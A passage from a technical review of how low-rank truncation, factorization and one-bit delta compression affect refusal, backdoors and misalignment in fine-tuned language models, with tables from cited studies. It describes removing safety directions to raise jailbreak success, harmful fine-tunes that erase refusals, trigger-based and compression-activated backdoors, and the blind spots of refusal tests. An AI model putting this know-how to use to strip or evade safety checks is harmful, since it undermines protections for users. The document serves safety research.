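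*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B on commonsense questions mainly increased the top singular values of its weight matrices. Truncating the whole matrix might preserve such an update. If so, the safety that Olmo 3 gained mostly from supervised fine-tuning might survive better than safety learned through DPO. But none of these four papers measured how much refusal survives truncation.

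An experiment on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, suggests the opposite. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT's weight matrices. Final accuracy hardly changed when they did this before fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions, but fell sharply when they did it afterwards. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on small singular values, and warn that removing them from an aligned model could erase its alignment.

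The comparison is not quite fair, because a model that loses directions before fine-tuning can learn to work around the loss. Even if fine-tuning put nothing new in the small directions, removing them afterward could lower accuracy when removing them beforehand does not. The warning about alignment is an inference, since the team tested no safety behavior.

### What happened to factorized models

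Asante and colleagues ran the broadest safety tests of factorized models. They compressed the pretrained versions of Llama 2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested ethics and fairness only on the compressed Llama models. They also tested chat models and models fine-tuned for mathematics and programming, but did not compress them. Because the compressed models had no safety update, the results can't show how much of such an update survives compression.

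The researchers used three methods. Plain SVD keeps the directions with the largest singular values. FWSVD first gives more weight to rows of the matrix that affect the model's errors more. They describe the third method, BASEL, as "semantically guided".

The compression level is the share of the *sum* of the singular values that compression keeps, not the share of the energy or the parameters. In the example above, the fine-tuned matrix's singular values add up to 16.9. Its top direction makes up 59% of that sum and 79% of the energy, so a 50% level would keep one direction out of four.

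The table gives results for Llama 2-13B, with the level after each method's name. In the ethics test, the model judges whether an action is wrong, first without worked examples in the prompt and then with them. In the disclosure test, the model is given personal details, such as a phone number, and then asked for them. The second column for this test shows results when the prompt also includes examples of refusing. The last column shows how often the model reproduced real email addresses from the Enron collection, averaged over whole and partial matches.

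| Version | Ethics, no examples | Ethics, examples | Disclosure, no examples | Disclosure, refusal examples | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 52.9% | 63.1% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 1.91% |
| SVD, 70% | 41.9% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 23.6% | 0.11% |
| SVD, 50% | 12.8% | 56.7% | 56.6% | 29.2% | 0.02% |
| FWSVD, 70% | 37.8% | 77.2% | 26.3% | 13.3% | 0.79% |
| FWSVD, 50% | 13.7% | 51.0% | 49.2% | 25.1% | 0.35% |
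| BASEL, 70% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 42.0% | 21.4% | 0.002% |
| BASEL, 50% | 13.5% | 59.4% | 42.4% | 27.3% | 0.03% |

(The paper's own comparison gives the uncompressed model an Enron rate of 3.99%, but that matches its figure for a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The 1.91% here comes from its results for the ordinary pretrained model.)

**Ethics.** Without examples, accuracy fell at every compression level, reaching 5% to 7.5% at the 30% level. But the uncompressed model was right only 52.9% of the time on a question with two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50%, so it showed little ethical judgment even before compression. Scores near 5% are far below chance, which suggests that the compressed models often failed to give a usable answer and were marked wrong for it, although the paper says that it scored only definite answers.

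With examples in the prompt, SVD and FWSVD improved at the 70% level, FWSVD by 14 points. The paper states that performance stayed below the uncompressed model's, but its table contradicts this. At the 30% level, scores ranged from 53.4% for SVD to 17.9% for BASEL.

Disclosure of personal details is the clearest harm, and a smaller model doesn't necessarily have the same problem. The uncompressed Llama 2-7B disclosed them 0% of the time without examples and 0.6% with refusal examples. Asante and colleagues attribute the increase of 21 to 51 points to damaged safety mechanisms. However, the uncompressed 13B model refused only 2.4% of the requests without examples, so lost refusals can't explain a rise that large.

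With refusal examples, SVD at the 70% level barely changed the refusal rate (49.0% compared with 49.3%), but disclosure rose by 20 points, so most of the new disclosures must have replaced answers that were neither refusals nor correct details. Compression may have made the model more likely to copy from the conversation.

A third version of the test included examples of disclosing the details. In that version, the disclosure rate stayed close to the uncompressed model's 33.5%. It fell slightly in most cases and rose to 34.3% for FWSVD at the 70% level.

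Compression reduced leakage of memorized email addresses in every case. For Qwen2.5-7B, leakage fell from 0.44% to zero at the 50% level. The compressed models almost never refused, so they seem to have forgotten the addresses. The chat version of Llama 2-13B also leaked only 0.02%, but it refused 58% of the requests. A low leakage rate can therefore come from either safety training or damaged memory.

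The adversarial robustness test measures how much accuracy falls when someone alters the wording of an input to cause a mistake. The uncompressed Llama model lost 18.8 points on film reviews, 37.5 on matching questions and 6.8 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The loss was smaller in seven of the nine compressed versions on film reviews, in all nine on matching questions and in only three on the last task. For Qwen, SVD at the 50% level reduced the losses from 22–63 points to 0.02–2.3 points.

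The paper reports how much accuracy the compressed models lose when the wording of the inputs changes, but not their accuracy on the original inputs. A model that guesses on every input would lose no accuracy either, so readers can't tell robustness from guessing. Two Llama versions did slightly better on altered film reviews than on the originals, which looks more like noise than resistance to attack.

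To test fairness, the researchers asked the models to predict from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000, then compared the predictions across race, sex and age. One measure is the gap between groups in how often the model predicts a high income. The other is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in the rate of correct high-income predictions and one in the rate of false ones.

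The uncompressed model's gaps were 0.01% and 0.05%. SVD raised them to 2.0% and 4.7% at the 70% level, and to 3.5% and 8.6% at the 30% level. BASEL barely changed them at the 50% level but raised them to 8.3% and 18.7% at 30%. FWSVD was erratic, with gaps of 0.02% and 16.7% at the 50% level and 3.2% and 4.3% at 30%. A model that predicts a low income for everyone would have no gap on either measure, so the uncompressed model's small gaps may not reflect careful judgment.

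The same difficulty affects most of these results, because factorizing whole matrices can damage all of a model's abilities. *LOWRANKARENA* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five factorization methods on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 80% of the parameters in the compressed matrices. Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests fell from 71.6% to between 35.3% and 59.0%, depending on the method, and guessing would score 35.7%. Even the best method nearly doubled the model's perplexity on web text, which measures how badly it predicts the next word.

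A safety score from a model in this state needs to be compared with scores for its other abilities. Truncating an update usually does less of this kind of damage because it leaves the starting weights unchanged.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) shows that someone can also cause the harm deliberately, by building a model that misbehaves only after low-rank compression.

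### Does truncation cut off the refusal direction?

Asante and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect compressed models to refuse less. It starts from the finding that refusal depends on a direction in the residual stream, $\hat r$. They write this direction in terms of a weight matrix's output directions:

$$\hat r = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\lambda_i u_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \hat r\cdot u_i$$

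After truncation to rank $k$, the matrix can produce only combinations of $u_1,\dots,u_k$. The closest it can get to $\hat r$ leaves a squared error of

$$\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2$$

Stronger compression can only increase this error or leave it unchanged. They conclude that a compressed model is less likely to produce a refusal.

The algebra is correct, but it measures whether the matrix *can* produce $\hat r$ exactly, and refusal depends on how much of $\hat r$ it *does* produce when a harmful request arrives. For an input $x$, that amount is

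$$\hat r\cdot Wx = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,\lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)$$

The error formula omits the singular values, which affect how much of the refusal signal survives truncation. Suppose the refusal direction $\hat r$ lies halfway between $u_1$ and $u_2$, the input lies halfway between $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the singular values are 10 and 0.1. The full matrix's output has a component of $(10+0.1)/2 = 5.05$ along $\hat r$. Truncating the matrix to rank 1 reduces this component to 5. The error formula gives 0.5 because half of the refusal direction's squared length lies outside the truncated matrix's output space, but the refusal signal falls by only 1%.

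If the input instead lay entirely along $v_2$, truncation would remove the whole signal. The argument therefore depends on properties of harmful inputs that the paper doesn't measure. The paper doesn't measure the $\lambda_i$ either.

The argument also treats a single matrix as the source of the refusal direction. Many matrices in many layers write to the residual stream, so one may make up for what another loses. The same algebra applies to any direction, including one that makes the model comply, so it gives no reason to expect compression to weaken refusal more than compliance.

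For updates, the argument fails at an earlier step. The compressed model's matrix is $W_{\text{start}}$ plus the truncated update. If the starting matrix has full rank, it can already produce every output direction, and truncating the update removes none of them. Truncation can still remove the connection that training added between harmful requests and $\hat r$, which the argument doesn't cover.

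### Ranking directions by the inputs they respond to

A singular value of a weight matrix $W$ shows how strongly the matrix would respond to an input along the corresponding direction, but not whether such inputs occur. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang et al., 2024) therefore ranks directions by their effect on real inputs. Its method, ActSVD, collects a layer's inputs $X$ while the model gives a chosen kind of response, then takes the SVD of $WX$ instead of $W$. The compressed matrix is $UU^\top W$, where the columns of $U$ are the top $k$ output directions of $WX$.

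The difference is easy to see in the four-entry example. Suppose harmful requests produce inputs of size 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 along the four coordinates:

$$WX = \operatorname{diag}(10, 5, 1, 0.9)\ \operatorname{diag}(0.01, 0.1, 1, 10) = \operatorname{diag}(0.1,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 9)$$

The direction that ranked last by singular value now ranks first, so truncating the whole matrix to rank 1 with this ranking would keep the entire update.

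Wei and colleagues applied ActSVD to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, which had extensive safety training. They built one projection, $\Pi_s$, from the directions most important for refusing harmful requests, and another, $\Pi_u$, from those most important for ordinary instructions. They then removed the part that refusals use and ordinary instructions don't:

$$W' = W - (I-\Pi_u)\,\Pi_s W$$

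Removing the safety-related part of the weights greatly weakened refusal in the 7B model, even when that part had a rank below 100 out of 4,096, or about 2.5%. One test targeted the top six safety directions while protecting the top 96 directions for ordinary instructions. The attack success rate on 100 harmful AdvBench requests rose from 0% to 71%. It reached 97% when the requests included text designed to defeat refusals. Average accuracy on six language tasks stayed at 58%.

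Without the protection for ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to 38% when the team removed only the most important safety direction. The most important safety directions therefore matter for other things too, as Ponkshe and colleagues also found. But Wei and colleagues still found a part that mattered mainly for safety, perhaps because they chose it using both kinds of prompt. The six tasks mostly involve choosing an answer, so they might not reveal damage to the model's writing.

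Wei and colleagues tested whether refusal needed these six directions. Six directions also restored refusal in Perin and colleagues' largest Llama update, but that experiment tested whether a few directions were enough for refusal, so the two numbers aren't comparable. The whole weights also include whatever the model learned in pretraining about recognizing harmful requests, so 2.5% is not an estimate of the safety update's rank.

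In another experiment, which is closer to compression, they removed the directions least important for refusals. As they removed more, the 7B model became more resistant to an attack that samples several answers to each request, while accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed above 50%. Results varied for attacks that add adversarial text. Low-rank compression of whole matrices therefore doesn't always weaken refusal, and which directions an engineer keeps can matter as much as how many.

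The test counted an attack as successful if the response lacked typical refusal phrases, so some of the improvement could come from needless refusals. This is plausible because the method uses refusals to choose directions.

This ranking carries over to updates better than the rest of the whole-matrix research. *LSSF* restored refusals by adding back part of a safety update, which it chose with a method based on ActSVD. An engineer compressing an update could similarly take the SVD of $\Delta W X$, with harmful requests, borderline requests and ordinary instructions all represented in $X$. A weak direction that borderline requests use heavily would then rank higher than it would by singular value alone. But this protects only the kinds of request that the engineer thought to include.

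## When the compressed update is the one that removed safety

If someone fine-tunes a chat model until it stops refusing harmful requests, compressing the update might undo the damage, but it could also preserve all of it. Truncation keeps the update's strongest directions at full strength and drops the rest, and recent experiments suggest that short harmful fine-tunes do most of their damage through those strongest directions.

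### How fine-tuning removes refusals

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trace the problem to research from 2023. Qi and colleagues showed that a small number of harmful examples could remove a chat model's refusals, and Lermen and colleagues did the same to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model using LoRA. Harmless data can weaken refusals too. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, argue that both kinds of data can teach a model to answer where it would originally have refused.

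The fine-tuned models' activations usually still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. In all 138, a simple classifier fitted to the original models' activations separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Lee and colleagues found a weaker separation after harmful fine-tuning. They also found that pretrained models without safety training separate the two nearly as well as chat models do, so the ability comes mostly from pretraining.

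Harmful fine-tuning only has to break the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, and a low-rank update may be enough to do that.

### Harm that fits in one direction

The lowest-rank example involves a slightly different kind of harm called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, the small file that stores a LoRA update. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model in *An Emergent Mirage*.

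A rank-1 update has only one singular direction, so truncating it to any rank $k \geq 1$ would leave it unchanged and remove none of the harm.

Rao and colleagues measured misalignment with eight harmless questions, and responses to harmful requests stayed largely the same, so their result doesn't show that one direction is enough to remove refusals. The effect was also fragile. A little good data seemed to realign the model almost permanently, though mostly because the good answers were longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

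A single direction may not be the most natural form of this harm either. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model with LoRA at 18 ranks between 2 and 512. Misalignment peaked near rank 50, but only about 2% of answers were misaligned and most of the effect came from two questions, so the peak may not mean much.

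Experiments on activations give mixed results. According to *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, adding a single vector to a model's activations can cause emergent misalignment. In *emergent misalignment on a budget*, a LoRA update in one layer was enough to cause it, but a vector derived from that update only partly reproduced the behavior.

### Removing the two strongest directions

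Lee and colleagues tested more directly where an update stores the loss of refusal. They used rank-16 LoRA to fine-tune chat models on up to 100 harmful examples, then subtracted the top two singular directions from the update of each matrix:

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{chat}} + \Delta W - \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top = W_{\text{chat}} + \sum_{i=3}^{16}\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Truncation to rank 2 would keep the two directions that this repair deletes and remove the other 14.

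The table shows how often the repaired models explicitly refused harmful AdvBench requests after short fine-tunes that changed only the attention matrices. The ranges cover different amounts of harmful data and different random seeds, and include only runs in which fine-tuning had removed most refusals.

| Model | Top one removed | Top two removed | Two random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
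| Llama-3.1-8B | 4–98% | 76–100% | 0–14% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 94–100% | 100% | 0–6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98–100% | 100% | 0–26% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88–100% | 100% | 0–26% |

In three of the four models, removing a single direction per matrix was nearly enough to repair the model. The repair also worked on other tests, though less completely. Averaged over 12 runs on three of the models, refusal on HarmBench rose from 0.3% to 81%, compared with 88% before the harmful fine-tuning. On StrongREJECT it rose from 0.3% to 82%, compared with 94% before. The repaired models refused only 0.8% of harmless XSTest requests, so they had not started refusing everything.

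The random control is weak because it removes much less of the update. In the Llama fine-tunes on 100 harmful examples, the top two directions held about 69% of the energy, while two random directions out of 16 would hold 12.5% on average. Removing more of any update should restore more refusals, even if the harm is spread evenly.

The repair became less reliable when Lee and colleagues trained Llama more thoroughly. They measured relative repair, which is the refusal rate after the repair divided by the original chat model's rate. It fell from 0.99 to 0.74 when fine-tuning changed the MLP matrices as well as the attention matrices, and to 0.35 when this wider training also ran for eight passes through the data instead of three.

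The table shows the wider fine-tune as training continues. Size means the Frobenius norm, averaged over the matrices. The size of the remainder is estimated from the other two averages as $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F\sqrt{1-p_1-p_2}$.

| Passes through the data | Size of update | Energy in top two | Size of remainder | Refusal after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.14 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 55% | 0.22 | 79% |
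| 3 | 0.47 | 59% | 0.30 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 60% | 0.39 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.70 | 61% | 0.44 | 34% |

The repair got worse with training, even though the top two directions held a growing share of the energy, so energy shares did not show where the harm was. The likely reason is that the other 14 directions tripled in absolute size and eventually could suppress refusal on their own. Li and colleagues found something similar in delta compression, where a constant relative error did more damage as the update grew.

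These failures were hard to detect from the singular values. Lee and colleagues built a detector that measured how evenly an update's energy was spread and compared the result with 75 harmless fine-tunes. It flagged only three of the 14 Llama fine-tunes that the repair failed to fix, and missed all ten that came from ordinary training. An attacker who knows about the repair can also defeat it.

Lee and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and other training methods might place the harm elsewhere. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) compared 38 adapters for a small Llama model, some made harmful by reversing the preferences in DPO. A classifier based on the adapters' singular values and directions separated these perfectly from healthy ones. Adapters built from activation differences destroyed the model's ability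 to write, but the classifier rated all of them healthier than every DPO adapter. A spectral pattern that reveals harm from one training method can therefore miss harm from another.

Lee and colleagues also tested more realistic training sets of 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful and the rest were ordinary instructions. Removing the top four directions restored refusal to between 98% and 100% in all nine runs. Some runs needed only one or two directions removed, but the singular values didn't show how many each run needed.

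How much usefulness the models lost depends on the measure. When the researchers removed the smallest number of directions that worked, the models kept 98% of their improvement at predicting reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement at matching the references' wording in their own answers. The top directions evidently held much of the useful learning as well as the harm, as Ponkshe and colleagues' results would suggest.

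### SafeLoRA and plain shrinking

A repair that removes most of an update should be compared with simply shrinking the whole update. Lee and colleagues ran this comparison for a version of SafeLoRA, the defense that projects a new update onto the directions separating a chat model from its pretrained version.

Let $\Delta_A$ again be the alignment update, with singular values $s_i$ and output directions $a_i$. The main version that Lee and colleagues tested multiplies the new update by

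$$C = \frac{\Delta_A\Delta_A^\top}{s_1^2} = \sum_i \left(\frac{s_i}{s_1}\right)^2 a_i a_i^\top$$

$C$ keeps the new update at full strength only along the strongest alignment direction. Along an alignment direction half as strong, it reduces the update to a quarter. $C$ is therefore not a true projection, which would keep the update at full strength along every alignment direction.

SafeLoRA normally uses a threshold to decide which matrices need this step. When Lee and colleagues applied the step to every matrix, only 8% to 17% of the update's size remained. As a control, they shrank each matrix's update by the same amount without changing its direction.

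| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal of harmful requests | Attention and MLP, five passes | Attention only, three passes |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0% | 0% |
| Projection | 88–96% | 80–94% |
| Plain shrinking to the same size | 48–78% | 28–70% |
| Projection onto random directions | 2–36% | 2–22% |

The alignment directions help against ordinary harmful fine-tuning, though plain shrinking accounts for a large part of the recovery. The projection onto random directions isn't a fair comparison, because it left 42% to 46% of the update's size. Lee and colleagues also tested two updates they had trained to resist the top-two repair. Projection and plain shrinking worked equally well on both, restoring refusal to at least 92%.

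At a middle threshold of 0.5, which left more of the update in place, projection restored at most 4% of refusals after ordinary harmful fine-tuning. The successful threshold removed at least 83% of the update's size, and the comparison doesn't measure usefulness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results suggest that SafeLoRA's safest settings can greatly reduce accuracy.

Lee and colleagues' results do not necessarily conflict with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, who found harmful training more effective along the top alignment directions than along random ones, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ponkshe and colleagues compared two equal-energy slices of an update, while Lee and colleagues compared a slice with a scaled-down copy of the whole update, which still contains its strongest harmful directions in their original proportions.

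*CSULoRA* (2026) presents a newer repair of the same kind. It splits a finished adapter into components by how much they overlap with an estimated safety subspace, then calculates a corrected adapter. The paper reports a much lower attack success rate with most of the useful learning intact. If simply shrinking the adapter would have worked nearly as well, little of this improvement comes from using the safety subspace.

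### What truncation would keep

The shrinking experiment also provides evidence that the top two directions are especially harmful. In the short attention-only fine-tunes, removing them left about 31% of the update's energy, or about 56% of its size ($\sqrt{0.31} \approx 0.56$), and refusal returned to at least 76%. Shrinking the whole update to 17% of its size or less brought refusal back to only 28% to 70%. The weaker directions did less damage than a much smaller copy of the whole update, so most of the harm must have come from the top two.

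Truncating the update to rank 2 wouldn't necessarily keep the harm, and Lee and colleagues didn't test whether it does. For example, a model might stop refusing only when an update pushes it past a threshold of 1. If the top two directions push by 0.8 and the rest by 0.3, the full update pushes by 1.1 and the model stops refusing. Removing the top two directions leaves a push of 0.3, and keeping only those two leaves 0.8, so the model refuses in both cases.

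For Llama, however, the threshold seems to be far below the strength of the full update. When the whole update was scaled down to less than a fifth of its size, the model still failed to refuse between 30% and 72% of harmful requests. Truncation to rank 2 would keep about 83% of the update's size, all of it in the most harmful directions, so it seems very unlikely to restore refusal.

With longer training, truncation and the top-two repair might both fail. After eight passes through the data, the 14 weaker directions alone were enough to prevent most refusals, and the top two alone probably were too.

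Abro and Tahir found instead that truncation usually restored refusals that fine-tuning had weakened. But they fine-tuned on skills such as resolving pronouns, so the loss of refusal was a side effect and could have been in the tail that truncation removes. Harmful examples all train the model to comply, and Sun and Troitskii expect a consistent pattern like this to be in the top directions, which truncation keeps. An engineer can't tell from the size of an update whether the loss of refusal was a side effect or the main thing the model learned. A company that truncates its customers' fine-tunes could therefore restore refusals in models trained on harmless data but not in those trained on harmful examples.

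Some evidence suggests that the harmful part of an update is also among its top directions when the update isn't limited to 16 directions. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. They took the top 20 output directions from the updates of two matrices in each layer and monitored them for unusual activity.

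In eight of nine setups, including full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, this method flagged at least 93% of responses to triggered prompts and falsely flagged less than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to trigger words that were common in normal conversations.

The strongest directions weren't always the ones that revealed the backdoor. In one model, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from others was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so it would have survived truncation to rank 20 but not to rank 6. These results don't establish what a truncated model would do, because activity along a direction doesn't prove that the direction causes the harmful response.

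Discarding a tail can also expose hidden harm, which is how Evans and Tanner explain the compression-activated backdoors they built into whole weight matrices.

### Why one-bit coding can remove the harm

*Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that one-bit compression made harmful fine-tunes much safer. The researchers fully fine-tuned chat models on harmful data, then used BitDelta, another team's method, to compress each model's update relative to the original chat model. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5.

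The table gives the average scores for fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples and for fine-tuning on ten examples that recast the model as an obedient agent. The last column shows how much of the increase in harmfulness remained after compression.

| Model and training data | Chat model | Fine-tuned | One bit | Increase kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, harmful examples | 1.10 | 3.34 | 1.13 | 1% |
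| Llama-2-13B, harmful examples | 1.01 | 3.69 | 1.46 | 17% |
| Mistral-7B, harmful examples | 2.87 | 4.68 | 4.20 | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B, obedient agent | 1.10 | 2.64 | 1.00 | none |
| Llama-2-13B, obedient agent | 1.01 | 3.06 | 1.40 | 19% |
| Mistral-7B, obedient agent | 2.87 | 4.84 | 4.54 | 85% |

(Fine-tuning barely changed the score of Qwen2-7B on the same requests, so compression had nothing to repair.)

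The paper's main result is a 66% reduction in harmfulness for Llama-2-7B. This understates the effect because the harmfulness scale starts at 1, so even a perfectly safe model would show a reduction of only 70%. The attack success rates, which measure the share of scores above 3, are less reliable. The paper reports a rate of 26% for Llama-2-13B after harmful training, which would allow an average score of at most 3.52, but it reports an average of 3.69.

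Mistral benefited much less. Its chat model already gave harmful responses to many requests, and Liu and colleagues note that the model's safety depended on a fixed system prompt. Moving back toward that chat model therefore protected it less.

One-bit coding also disabled most of the backdoors that Liu and colleagues trained. With the trigger present, the attack success rate fell from 47% to 0% in Llama-2-7B, from 65% to 1% in Llama-2-13B and from 76% to 16% in Qwen2-7B. In Mistral it fell only from 66% to 64%.

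Compression was erasing newly learned behavior, whether harmful or not. In another test, the trigger made the model begin its answer with a harmless marker sentence. One-bit coding cut the share of answers with the marker from 95% to 9% in Llama-2-7B, and from 83% to 34% in Mistral.

Compression also removed much of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same chat models on 2,000 ordinary instructions and tested them on the factual questions in TriviaQA. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 48.2% to 63.9%, and compression lowered it to 57.6%. The paper reports this as a loss of about 10% relative to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but the compressed model kept only 60% of the gain from fine-tuning. Llama-2-13B kept 46%. Storing two or three bits per entry brought the larger model's accuracy close to that of the full fine-tune, but attacks succeeded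 slightly more often.

Compressing the entire fine-tuned model with standard 8-bit or GPTQ quantization had almost no effect on harmfulness. So the safety benefit of compressing the update comes from weakening it while leaving the chat model's own weights intact, not from rounding itself.

One-bit coding weakens every singular direction, typically to about 64% of its strength, while truncation keeps the top directions at full strength and removes the rest. When the harm lies in the top directions, only one-bit coding weakens it.

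A reduction to 64% seems too mild to explain the whole recovery, because Llama-3.1-8B still complied with many requests when Lee and colleagues shrank its update to less than a fifth of its original size. The harmful fine-tunes in the one-bit study may have been weaker, so that a modest reduction was enough to restore refusals. That would fit the Llama 2 models, whose scores stayed well below 5 after fine-tuning, but not the backdoored Qwen model, where the attack had succeeded 76% of the time.

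The updates may also have been a poor match for one-bit coding. The 64% figure assumes the entries follow a bell curve. If a short fine-tune changed only one entry in ten, all by the same amount $c$, the same calculation (the squared average size of the entries, divided by their average square) would give $(0.1c)^2/(0.1c^2) = 0.1$. Before BitDelta adjusts the scale, one-bit coding would keep a tenth of the update's strength and put noise in the 90% of entries that training had not changed. Truncation would not do this to an update with a few dominant directions.

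Liu and colleagues did not report how many entries changed and did not try truncation or plain shrinking on the same models. Their study is good evidence that one-bit coding can undo harmful fine-tuning of a well-aligned chat model, but an engineer shouldn't expect the same protection from a low-rank file of the same size.

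## Whether refusal tests would reveal a partial loss

Most of the evidence that refusal survives compression comes from giving a model about a hundred plainly harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. This test would catch a model that had lost its refusals entirely, but it could easily miss one that answers one harmful request in fifty, complies with jailbreaks it used to resist, or stops refusing after a little more training.

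### What zero harmful answers rule out

If a model answers a share $p$ of requests harmfully, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a perfect score on 100 requests, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 3%. A model with that score could therefore still give 30,000 harmful answers to a million similar requests. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a perfect score on all 520 AdvBench requests would lower the bound to 0.57%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 requests, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

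The search for an effective rank makes this problem worse. A truncated model that gives harmful answers to 1% of requests has a 37% chance of giving none in a test of 100 requests. Perin and colleagues report the smallest rank that passes, so if a low rank passed by chance, they would report it as the effective rank.

Small differences between models are even harder to detect. Kaur estimates that an engineer needs about 3,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a harmful rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 requests, the chance is only 23%.

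These figures also assume that every request provides new information, but many AdvBench requests are near-copies of one another. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pooled AdvBench with two other benchmarks, removed near-duplicates, and kept only 360 of the 520. Kaur gives a standard correction for requests that come in groups of average size $m$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between answers in the same group:

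$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 100 requests provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 3% to roughly 5.5%.

### Requests that AdvBench leaves out

Even with a larger sample, the bound would cover only requests like those in the sample. AdvBench consists of short, openly harmful instructions. Aligned models refuse nearly all of them when asked plainly, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), yet adding text from an automated attack raised the attack success rate above 80% on some models. Perin and colleagues' truncation test included no jailbreaks, borderline requests or long conversations.

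A change that saves computation can make a model easier to jailbreak even if the model still refuses plain harmful requests. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) found this in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. The models ran about two thirds to three quarters of the usual number of experts, which speeds them up without compressing any weight update.

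The table shows the share of 472 harmful requests that got a harmful answer, before and after the change. One jailbreak banned apologies and disclaimers, and the other set the opening words of the answer.

| Model | Plain request | Apologies forbidden | Opening dictated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7.6 → 7.6% | 46.6 → 65.0% | 79.9 → 86.7% |
| OLMoE | 3.4 → 2.8% | 24.2 → 33.7% | 30.9 → 36.2% |
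| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 12.3 → 15.7% | 43.6 → 50.2% | 45.3 → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.3 → 1.3% | 10.0 → 5.8% | 5.5 → 1.9% |

Testing Qwen1.5-MoE with only plain requests would have shown no net change. Other common checks would not have revealed the loss either. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by less than two points, and needless refusals on XSTest fell from 24.0% to 18.8%, which looks like an improvement. Qwen3-30B became safer under both jailbreaks, so one model's result does not reliably predict another's.

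Long conversations need their own tests too. Lee and colleagues repaired a model by removing the top two directions of its fine-tuning update, then tested it with harmful requests in jailbreak templates. The repaired model refused in 12 of the 13 cases where the original model had refused. The exception was a five-turn conversation, but one failure is only weak evidence that the repair is less reliable in long conversations.

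### When two scorers disagree

Even with good requests, the result depends on how the engineer scores the answers. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests twice, once by searching the first 400 characters for typical refusal phrases and once with the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B. The two methods gave different results for 9,653 answers, or 10.6%.

In 92% of the disagreements, the answer contained no refusal phrase but the classifier rated it safe. For example, when asked for a program to steal data from a company, one damaged model repeated the request and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical." *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) recognizes three kinds of safe answer (refusal, prevention and redirection), and a search for refusal phrases is likely to miss the last two.

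The choice of scorer can change the conclusion, because a scorer that counts only explicit refusals misses answers that are safe without a refusal phrase. When Lee and colleagues kept harmful training from changing a model's lower layers, explicit refusals still fell almost to zero, but the share of answers that were safe without a refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%.

Automated judges also make more mistakes on unusual text. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, reports that its judge's labels matched human labels for only 61.5% of answers in one jailbreak test. The judge marked a refusal as harmful because the model had replaced letters with digits, as the prompt asked. It also marked some harmful answers as safe when they lacked punctuation or were formatted as code.

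Potraghloo and colleagues had people check many of the answers behind their largest effect. When only clearly harmful answers were counted, the increase on Qwen1.5-MoE was 13.6 points instead of 18.4, because the judge had also counted most partial answers as harmful.

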